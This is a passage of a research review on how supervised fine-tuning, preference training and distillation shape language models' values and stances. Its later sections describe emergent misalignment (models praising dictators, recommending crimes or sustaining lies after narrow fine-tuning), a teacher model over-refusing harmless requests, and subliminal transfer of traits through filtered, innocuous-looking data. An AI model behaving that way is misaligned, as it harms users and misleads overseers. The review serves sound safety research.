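GPT-4o's labels seem reliable for most purposes. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with its labels on 92 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label for 93 percent of 25,000 answers. But for some topics, it is unclear what counts as support or opposition. The researchers gave GPT-4o only the phrase "family and relationship values," so it could count a defense of either traditional marriage or same-sex couples as support. When they later trained a model toward traditional family structures, which they counted as opposition, measured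 opposition rose by 20 points and support by 18.

Even a perfect stance label leaves out much of what people mean by values. It doesn't show whether a model is honest, what it does when two values conflict, or how it acts when it can use tools. It also gives the same score to a model that refuses to discuss immigration and one that carefully presents both sides.

### SFT moves stances early

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, which had only been pretrained, on two sets of demonstrations. They used Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples.

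To find out which stances these datasets contain, the researchers retrieved the examples most similar to their test questions and classified them in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3 percent of the retrieved examples were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67 percent were supportive.

The models moved toward their demonstrations. On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutrality by 38 points, while SFT on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point and raised support by 15. The WildChat shift was nearly complete after 9 percent of training, close to the first saved checkpoint, so it may have happened sooner.

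Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was created to teach models what to think about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62 percent were refusals and only 38 percent gave a balanced discussion. A model that imitates this mixture learns to avoid taking sides more than it learns to weigh the arguments.

### How far do stances drift during preference training?

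The researchers then continued training on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. For HH-RLHF, people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The training methods were DPO, SimPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift." Their results for UltraFeedback, in percentage points, are less uniform than that:

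| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| | Oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Climate change action | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |
| | Oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

A shift of 27 points is too large to call minimal. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 18 points, more than the 15 points SFT on Alpaca had added to the smaller Llama model. It would be fairer to describe these shifts as smaller than the largest SFT shifts.

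Neutrality fell in all nine cases, possibly because preference training made the models more willing to answer. A model that had learned refusals from WildChat would then state more opinions, even if the preference data favored no particular opinion. This explanation remains untested because the researchers sorted neutral demonstrations into refusals and balanced discussions but did not do the same for the models' answers.

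The comparison between stages is also uneven. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 40 times as high for SFT as for PPO and SimPO. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable across losses, but a stage with such small steps is likely to change a model less, whatever its data contain. The DPO result is more informative because DPO's learning rate was half that of SFT. DPO still moved no stance in the table by more than 13 points.

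### Pairs with opposite stances

To find out whether the algorithms or the data caused the small shifts, Bhatia and colleagues built a preference dataset with a strong contrast in values. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once instructed to support a value and once instructed to oppose it. The supporting answer is always the chosen one in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer is always chosen in the other.

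The label on each of these answers comes from the instruction used to generate it, not from anyone comparing the answers, so the pairs resemble source-labeled pairs even though one model wrote both answers. The experiment therefore tests whether a preference loss can change a model's stance, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned anyone's standard for a good answer.

The paper's appendix gives the drift for every topic. Averaged over all 11, the chosen stance changed by this many percentage points:

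| Model and SFT data | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Alpaca-trained model | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

The last two rows don't name a model because the appendix lists the same drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen after SFT on Alpaca, but different times for when the drifts occurred. One set of magnitudes is presumably a copying error.

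DPO had the largest effect on the WildChat models. According to Bhatia and colleagues, it amplifies a stance the model already leans toward but moves the model only partway toward a stance it rarely takes. They cite the Llama model's answers on immigration, where training toward opposition shifted the answers by 46 points. They label this a change in support in the main text, but their appendix shows that opposition rose by 46 points and support fell by 6.

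Other topics fit their account less well. Training toward opposition raised the Llama model's opposition to abortion by 90 points and to the death penalty by 81. On five of the 11 topics, opposition rose by more than 50 points, enough to make it the most common stance regardless of its starting level. On average, the Llama model even moved further toward opposition than toward support, though opposition may have had more room to grow.

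Qwen's results fit the account better. When DPO trained it to oppose climate action, its support fell by 37 points, but neutrality rose by 28 and opposition by only 8. Neither answer in the training pairs was meant to be neutral, and the DPO loss doesn't control what happens to answers outside the pairs. Pushing down support can therefore leave a model neutral instead of opposed.

PPO barely moved the WildChat models, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty, but the same penalty didn't prevent large shifts in the Alpaca models. Training those models toward opposition moved the average by 36 points, with a maximum of 54 on economic and social policy, and PPO caused larger shifts than DPO on eight of the 11 topics. PPO learns only from answers that the model itself writes, and the WildChat models mostly declined to take a side, so PPO may have had few opinions to reward or penalize.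 Alpaca-trained models state opinions more often.

SimPO raised support in the WildChat models but hardly ever raised opposition. Bhatia and colleagues attribute its small effects to its loss, whose updates weaken once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin. They varied the margin and found little change, and they take this as evidence that the design of the loss keeps the effects small. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times SimPO's, and if SimPO's effects were small because of its lower learning rate, changing the margin wouldn't have made much difference either.

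The paper's description of β also conflicts with the mathematics of DPO. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps a DPO-trained model closer to its reference model and a larger β lets it move further, and they report that varying β confirmed this. But in the formula for DPO's optimal policy, a smaller β allows a larger departure, and they describe β in this standard way for PPO. If their DPO runs did show the opposite, the reason must be how training progressed. For example, DPO's gradient is multiplied by β, so a small β can slow training if the optimizer doesn't correct for it.

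The fairest comparison is between DPO on UltraFeedback and DPO on the synthetic pairs, because the algorithm is the same. The largest reported shift is 13 points with UltraFeedback and 90 with the synthetic pairs, so DPO can overturn a stance from SFT if the preference data favor a different one strongly enough. The contrast between the paired answers may not be the only cause of the larger shift, because the synthetic prompts all concern the 11 topics, whereas UltraFeedback covers a wide range of requests.

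### What ordinary preference pairs contrast

Bhatia and colleagues also measured how much the chosen and rejected answers differed in stance. In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most pairs differed very little. When two answers earn equal rewards, RLHF's optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. So if judges reward style and ignore stance, the stances from SFT should remain.

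Audits of preference data give a more detailed picture, though they don't all measure contrast. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, developed a list of human values from work in philosophy and related fields and used it to label 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. These were the results:

| Value | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
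| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

They then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to three full datasets. People checked 500 of its labels and found 84 percent correct. Values related to information were the most common in all three datasets, and values such as well-being and justice were the least common.

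Bhatia and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that preference pairs contain little contrast in values, but it shows only how often each value comes up. Those frequencies could be the same whether every pair set a just answer against an unjust one or the two answers always agreed. Obi and colleagues classified only one answer from each pair in one of the datasets, and another dataset had only one answer per prompt. The audit does suggest that most of the data concern requests for information, where questions of justice or rights seldom arise.

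*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its judges express. If both answers in every pair are secular, for example, the labels can't show whether the judges prefer secular or religious answers.

Their method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each input with a few active features, then finds recurring differences, and a language model describes each one in words. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. The features achieved about 67 percent of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels, so they explain much, but not all,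 of what judges respond to.

The contrasts in a preference dataset depend on how its developers generated the answers. Ordinary random sampling, as in HH-RLHF and PRISM, mostly produces pairs that differ in style, tone and whether the model refuses. Community Alignment, another dataset, prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, so its pairs differ more in substance, such as whether an answer discusses social justice or takes an optimistic view.

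Refusals also reflect a model's values, and ordinary pairs do contain a strong signal about them, but its direction differs between datasets. In HH-RLHF, an answer that complied with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win. In LMArena, where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on conflicting signals about when to refuse.

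Movva and colleagues tested whether these labels affect what a model learns. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the judges had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a reward model on the changed dataset. The swap raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where chance is 25 percent, so a small part of the data had been enough to make a model trained on the original labels prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy in other areas hardly changed.

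A strong contrast can also mislead a reward model. Community Alignment's judges were 34 points less likely to prefer answers that emphasized environmental sustainability. Three-quarters of these judges described themselves as politically center or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the conversations, so the judges seem to have been rejecting off-topic advice. A reward model could still learn to penalize environmental concerns even where they are relevant.

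*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to characterize preference data before training starts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in a summary of the research called *predictive data debugging* that the method predicts which behaviors DPO will amplify or suppress. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation between behaviors in what the model learned (R² = 0.9). If that holds for stances as well, developers could estimate before training how much a preference dataset will change a model's values.

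### Can later training undo a learned stance?

SFT comes first in these experiments, so its influence could be due to the method or to its place in the sequence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied both. They used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, choosing those where the majority answers of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. For each pair of groups they built 11 training sets, with the share of answers from one group rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

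One experiment used SFT to produce 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that ranged from always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. Each version then received further training on every mixture of Republican and Democratic answers. A second round of SFT removed the old preference, whatever it was. Every version reached an even balance when the new data contained between 40 and 60 percent Democratic answers.

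DPO preserved more of the earlier preference. Training on a balanced mixture left the models' preferences close to what they had been, and reversing a strong preference took data in which a clear majority of answers favored the opposite one. The researchers also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. When the training sequence included GRPO, some models couldn't reach an even balance with any mixture. This is probably because a model with an extreme preference gives the same answer in nearly every sample, which leaves GRPO with almost no differences in reward to learn from.

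This suggests that the stances from SFT last because DPO and GRPO start from them and have difficulty moving far away, not just because SFT came first. A later round of SFT can replace them. This also fits the experiment in which alternating rounds of SFT repeatedly erased the gains from DPO.

The first stage can still have an effect that doesn't show up in a model's usual answers. Liu and colleagues told models that had come to side with Democrats to disregard earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. In the two-stage runs, this changed 39 percent of the answers that had matched the Democratic majority when the first stage had been neutral, 14 percent when it had favored Democrats, and only 2 percent when it had favored Republicans. A clear early preference therefore seems to make a model harder to sway by prompting, even if later training reverses that preference.

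Liu and colleagues also found that SFT doesn't always reproduce the proportions in its data. On reworded versions of training questions, the models gave the majority group's answer even more often than it appeared in the data. The same was true when the researchers used each model's full probabilities rather than just its top answer. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers were much closer to the proportions in the data.

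### Gemini after SFT alone

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a related question in much larger models. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update, the team applied Gemini's SFT data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. It then compared the resulting models with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

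The tests included moral dilemmas for an AI system, harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful. In another test, the models had to speed up a program and could cheat on the timing. The models also responded to 50,000 anonymized user prompts, and automated graders checked the responses for problem behaviors. The SFT-only and production models had very similar results on all the tests. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, which its members had not expected.

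Google DeepMind limits this conclusion to Gemini and notes that it may not hold for future versions. In the comments, one reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, in which case the result would be weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do. The same reader thought the tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning affects most. Another asked what counted as SFT, since it could include training a model on answers it gave under a special system prompt.

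A third reader asked how the models had scored before SFT. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the contribution of SFT from that of pretraining. Even with it, the two are hard to separate, because a model fresh from pretraining tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to their prompts to get answers from base models, and they deliberately left the origin of values in pretraining to later research. Their results show how SFT changed the stances the base models expressed, but a model could already have learned all the relevant positions in pretraining, and SFT could then determine which of them it expresses.

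### Safety training that survives later training

If preference training changes existing behavior only so far, what one round teaches might survive the next. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this with models that use tools. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated jobs in which a careless action can cause harm. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. Before safety training, one model made up a dose and entered it in the patient's record. Afterward, it asked the user which dose to enter.

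Plaut ran DPO on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using pairs in which one attempt at a task had scored much higher than the other for safety or for helpfulness. Some models trained on safety first and helpfulness second, others in the reverse order. To measure persistence, Plaut compared them with models trained on only one of the two goals:

persistence of safety = [safety(safety, then helpfulness) − safety(helpfulness only)] / [safety(safety only) − safety(helpfulness only)]

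A value of 1 means that the later helpfulness training preserved the full effect of the safety training, and a value of 0 means that it erased that effect. The average was 0.84 at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.05. Individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

The KL penalty doesn't seem to explain this. The reference model in the second round was the safety-trained model, but a penalty of the same strength in the first round still let the models change much more. The results also don't show that early training generally lasts, because safety training had the stronger effect in both orders. When helpfulness came first, its persistence through safety training averaged only 0.11 at the lower β and 0.04 at the higher one.

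One explanation is that the safety-trained agents were already close to a good solution for helpfulness, so the second round had little to improve. Another is that the helpfulness training was weak for some unrelated reason, which Plaut doubts but hasn't ruled out. Across all the training runs, models that gained safety tended to lose helpfulness, even when trained on both at once. Some attempts in the training data had scored well on both, but DPO didn't teach the models to do the same.

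The results also differ from earlier findings that further training on harmless data weakened chatbots' refusals of harmful requests. Most ToolEmu tasks are legitimate requests that call for caution instead of refusal. Developers had already given all four models safety training, yet the models scored only about 1.4 to 1.7 out of 3 for safety before Plaut's training, so whatever they had learned about refusing harmful requests had not made them careful with tools.

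### Who wrote the demonstrations?

SFT and preference training are stages in the training of one model, but the data for one stage often come from another model that has been through both. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat and text-davinci-003 wrote those in Alpaca, and OpenAI had used RLHF to train both. The WildChat models learned their refusals through SFT, but judgments and rewards may well have shaped those refusals earlier, during preference training at OpenAI.

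Developers can also bring preferences into SFT by filtering the demonstrations, for example with a reward model. Liu and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on a political leaning even through its answers to mathematics problems.

None of the pages on Gemini's SFT-only models specify who or what wrote the demonstrations they were trained on. If earlier Gemini models trained with reinforcement learning wrote some of them, the SFT-only models could resemble the production models partly because they copied the results of that training, even though they skipped the reinforcement learning stage themselves.

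Newer training methods make the stages harder to separate. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how developers moved from a single sequence of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning in 2022 and 2023 to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2025. By 2026, some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one through distillation, in which several teacher models guide a student model on answers the student writes. A stance in the student could then come from any of the teachers, each with its own history of SFT and reinforcement learning. Experiments with one round of SFT followed by one round of preference training can't show which teacher it came from.

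## What do demonstrations teach that nobody intended?

Developers choose demonstrations to teach something specific, such as correct answers or a helpful tone, but training also pulls a model toward everything else the examples have in common. Demonstrations about numbers, code or science can change a model's favorite animal, its honesty or its willingness to put people at risk. Some of these effects appear only under particular training settings. Others pass between models with different origins when one is trained on the other's correct answers to ordinary exam questions.

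### Early claims about style

In *LIMA*, an early study, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. They trained a 65-billion-parameter model by SFT on only 1,000 demonstrations, most of them from forums and how-to sites. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases.

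For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the smaller models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than before on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, because they had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style without its accuracy. Imitation worked much better for a single narrow task, such as answering one type of factual question.

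Later results show that copying enough examples can also transfer ability. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, SFT on another model's reasoning for 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 60 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The hypothesis is also hard to test because, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), it never precisely defines terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Even if the hypothesis is right about abilities, it offers little reassurance about values. If a few examples can select a way of writing that a model already knows, they might also select the character of a writer it already knows.

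### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to the trait. In one experiment, they instructed the teacher in its system prompt to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered out anything that hinted at the trait, then trained a student on the sequences by SFT. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction. Code and written reasoning also transmitted traits, including misalignment, a tendency to give harmful or deceptive answers.

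*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect for preferences about animals and extended it to preferences about people. Each student model was trained on 10,000 sequences. In one case, a control student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06 percent of answers, while a student whose teacher had a preference for Trump named him in about 78 percent.

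A simple classifier could barely tell number sequences written by a teacher that preferred pandas from the control's, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.5. The effect of training on such sequences varied by animal and model. Sequences from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers made the Qwen student less likely to name those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

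### Why the starting model matters

Subliminal learning works most reliably when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose both start with weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one small gradient step, d, that lowers some loss L, such as one that is low for models that express a preference for owls.

When the student then sees a request for numbers, the teacher's outputs differ from its own by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A small step that reduces the squared difference between their outputs moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's is proportional to

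d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the student's step never raises L. The love of owls affects the result only through d, and the numbers affect it only through J, so the data need not mention owls. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and the overlap could then be negative. The theorem covers only one small step and allows the overlap to be zero, so it does not predict when a trait will become noticeable.

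*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in real language models, the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction, and training on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. The direction's effect on the numbers is specific to each model, which would explain why a different model can't recover the preference from them. The adaptive optimizers that developers normally use transmitted the preference, but plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, did not, because a few very large gradients overwhelmed the weak signal.

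A single direction probably doesn't explain every case. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on unrelated data from a teacher with that skill. The student reached 59.8 percent accuracy, while the best single direction raised accuracy from 27.3 to only 48.8 percent.

The training method matters too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models trained with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9 percent with no system prompt. It is unclear whether the same limits apply to the OpenAI models that produced the strongest results in the original experiments,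 because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Attitudes to harm in exam answers

Most of these experiments use teachers with a preference for the animal being tested. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that such experiments can't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal. Teachers with opposite attitudes to the same thing provide a better test.

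In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests or refusals, and used them to train student models built from other base models. They tested the students on ManagerBench, where an agent must choose between achieving its operational goal and avoiding a risk to people.

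Both student models avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher than after learning from the harm-accepting one. The rates were 58.7 and 31.0 percent of scenarios for Qwen2.5-7B, and 51.5 and 28.1 percent for Granite-4.1-8B, which comes from a different developer. Learning only the concept of harm would not push students in opposite directions, so they had apparently acquired something closer to a preference.

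The two teachers would have chosen different tokens at about 2 percent of positions in the answers. These tokens were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather." Leaving these positions out of the training loss narrowed the gap by 59 percent for Granite and 29 percent for Qwen. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not eliminate the gap. But the effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and the students' willingness to comply with harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers'.

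Tang and Yen also tried to repair the students, but SFT on safety data lowered harm avoidance in the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher from 31.0 to 3.5 percent and raised the success rate of harmful requests from 20.5 to 60 percent. DPO with matched prompts raised harm avoidance to 39.3 percent, still below the 52.1 percent that a student of the unmodified teacher reached with the same treatment.

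### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Demonstrations of a narrow kind of bad behavior can also change a model's values more broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48.

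A control experiment showed that the flawed code alone was not enough to produce the effect. Betley and colleagues kept the code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they trained on this version instead. The original demonstrations looked like the work of someone slipping flaws into a stranger's program, whereas the new requests made the same code look like cooperative teaching. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intent as well as from the code.

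Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful answers for combinations of three topics and four tasks. The resulting misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine is more likely to tutor badly in finance than to summarize a medical text badly.

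### Why does the misalignment spread?

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why training on bad examples of a narrow task can change a model's behavior on other tasks. The bad examples might be evidence about their author, leading the model to write as a reckless person would on any subject. Or the changes needed to learn the narrow task might happen to affect other behavior.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions during fine-tuning on bad examples lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up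 to 45.4 percent of the time without any fine-tuning.

This supports the first explanation, with two reservations. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it may have had little to generalize from. The control with educational code also did not work as expected in this smaller model. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. The two datasets differed in the expected direction at the first training step, but only slightly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning help predict how misaligned its answer will be afterward, which also suggests that the relevant structure is already present.

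Training examples can cause misalignment without being harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. With the mathematics answers, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to over 60 percent at the worst. When answering in their own words, the trained models gave wrong answers, but on multiple-choice questions they still assigned higher probability to the right ones. The researchers suspect that asserting what the model still represents as false causes the misalignment.

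They then taught models single false facts about current events in two ways. In one version, they instructed a model to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. In the other, they described a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the students saw only the resulting conversations. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. In the first version, students that still represented the truth more strongly after training tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions.

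Deceit is another possible cause besides inconsistency. A model that must never admit a falsehood writes like someone keeping up a lie, and a student model could learn the deceit along with the false claim. That would fit Nadaf's first explanation equally well. In either case, screening the data for harmful content would not help much. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false-fact dataset, though it readily caught openly harmful medical and financial advice.

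### On-policy distillation

In SFT on a teacher's outputs, the teacher writes the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it and the teacher scores every token:

score = log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π(token | text so far)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher would give it 5 percent, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would give it 80 percent, the score is about +0.47. The average score over the student's own text is −KL(π ‖ π_teacher), which is highest when the student matches the teacher. On-policy distillation therefore trains the student to imitate a model instead of a fixed demonstration set.

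On-policy distillation is popular because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab cites results for Qwen3 in which it raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 74.4 percent with 1,800 hours of GPU time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 percent with 17,920 hours. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it. Lambert and Timbers trace the version with several specialist teachers to MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, and report that DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra expanded it to more than ten teachers. The developers of MAI-Thinking-1 combined their specialists through SFT instead. The subject of each prompt determines which teacher scores the answer in MiMo-V2-Flash, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

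If a teacher has reached the RLHF optimum π⋆, on-policy distillation minimizes KL(π ‖ π⋆), the same quantity RLHF minimizes. The student is therefore optimized for the teacher's reward, including any part of it the developers failed to notice, even though its training never uses that reward directly.

### Which values travel with it?

On-policy distillation can only reinforce what a student writes. In the synthetic experiments of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students' accuracy on a new procedure rose from near zero to above 95 percent. When the task depended on facts they didn't know, accuracy never rose much above 30 percent, because the teacher could only score the students' guesses. A value that the student never expresses might be equally hard to transfer.

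Misalignment transfers anyway. Askin and colleagues started a teacher and a student from the same aligned model, made the teacher misaligned, and trained the student on harmless prompts. They compared SFT on the teacher's answers, on-policy distillation, and off-policy distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's full probabilities for each next token in the teacher's answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the misalignment rate was 6.7 percent before training and 83.3 percent for the teachers. The students' rates depended on the method and the prompts:

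| Training method | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

When the researchers discarded the student's misaligned answers before each update of on-policy distillation, the student became as misaligned as it did without the filter. The teacher determined where the misalignment appeared. A student scored by a teacher trained on bad medical tutoring gave misaligned answers in much the same places even when a model trained on bad sports summaries had written the text. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students back close to their original rates of misaligned answers.

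The mathematics column shows that mathematics problems transmitted much less misalignment than varied prompts, but the students' rates were still more than three times the original rate. In recipes with specialist teachers, a mathematics specialist with a bad disposition could therefore affect more than a student's mathematics, at least if the two share a starting model.

Other traits also pass this way. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), about 5,000 samples were enough to make every student more likely than its control to name the teacher's favorite animal. Tang and Yen found a smaller effect across different base models: Granite avoided harm in 42.5 percent of scenarios after the harm-avoiding teacher scored its answers, and in 33.4 percent after the harm-accepting teacher did. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's hidden trait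 can pass to a student even when the judge gives only one score for each whole answer.

Distillation can also pass on a teacher's good traits, and it does not always pass on the bad ones. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation passed on a teacher's resistance to harmful requests better than off-policy distillation did. In *SafeSteer* (2026), which uses a localized form of on-policy distillation, the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but its students learned its safety behavior without this excessive caution.

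### Do written principles and reasons help?

Demonstrations can leave it unclear whether the people who wrote them valued neutrality or expert opinion, but a written principle can make this explicit. *PolicyAlign* (2026) combines principles with on-policy distillation. The teacher is a model with a written safety policy in its prompt, and the student learns to answer as the teacher would, but without the policy in its own prompt. The teacher can apply the policy to any prompt, even one nobody has written an example for.

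The result depends on how well the teacher applies the principles. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) suggests that the principles may teach a student real safety boundaries instead of shortcuts tied to particular answers. But it also found that training could collapse, and traced the collapse to the written constitution's effect on the teacher. Its remedy is to recalibrate the teacher before distillation.

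Demonstrations can also include reasons. In 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples, the response declines at least part of a harmful or toxic request and explains why. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. Zhou and colleagues did not compare these examples with refusals that gave no reasons, so the effect of the explanations is unknown.

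A fair comparison would train two models on the same demonstrated answers, add reasons to one model's training set, and test both on unfamiliar cases. The educational-code experiment comes close, since the code stayed the same and only the stated purpose changed. It shows that a reason can limit how far a bad lesson generalizes, but not that a reason helps a good lesson generalize.

Inoculation prompting may offer only partial protection against misalignment. It adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behavior, so that the behavior looks like obedience. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models trained this way appeared aligned on general tests but remained misaligned on prompts that resembled their training data.

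## Can preference training carry a model past its examples?

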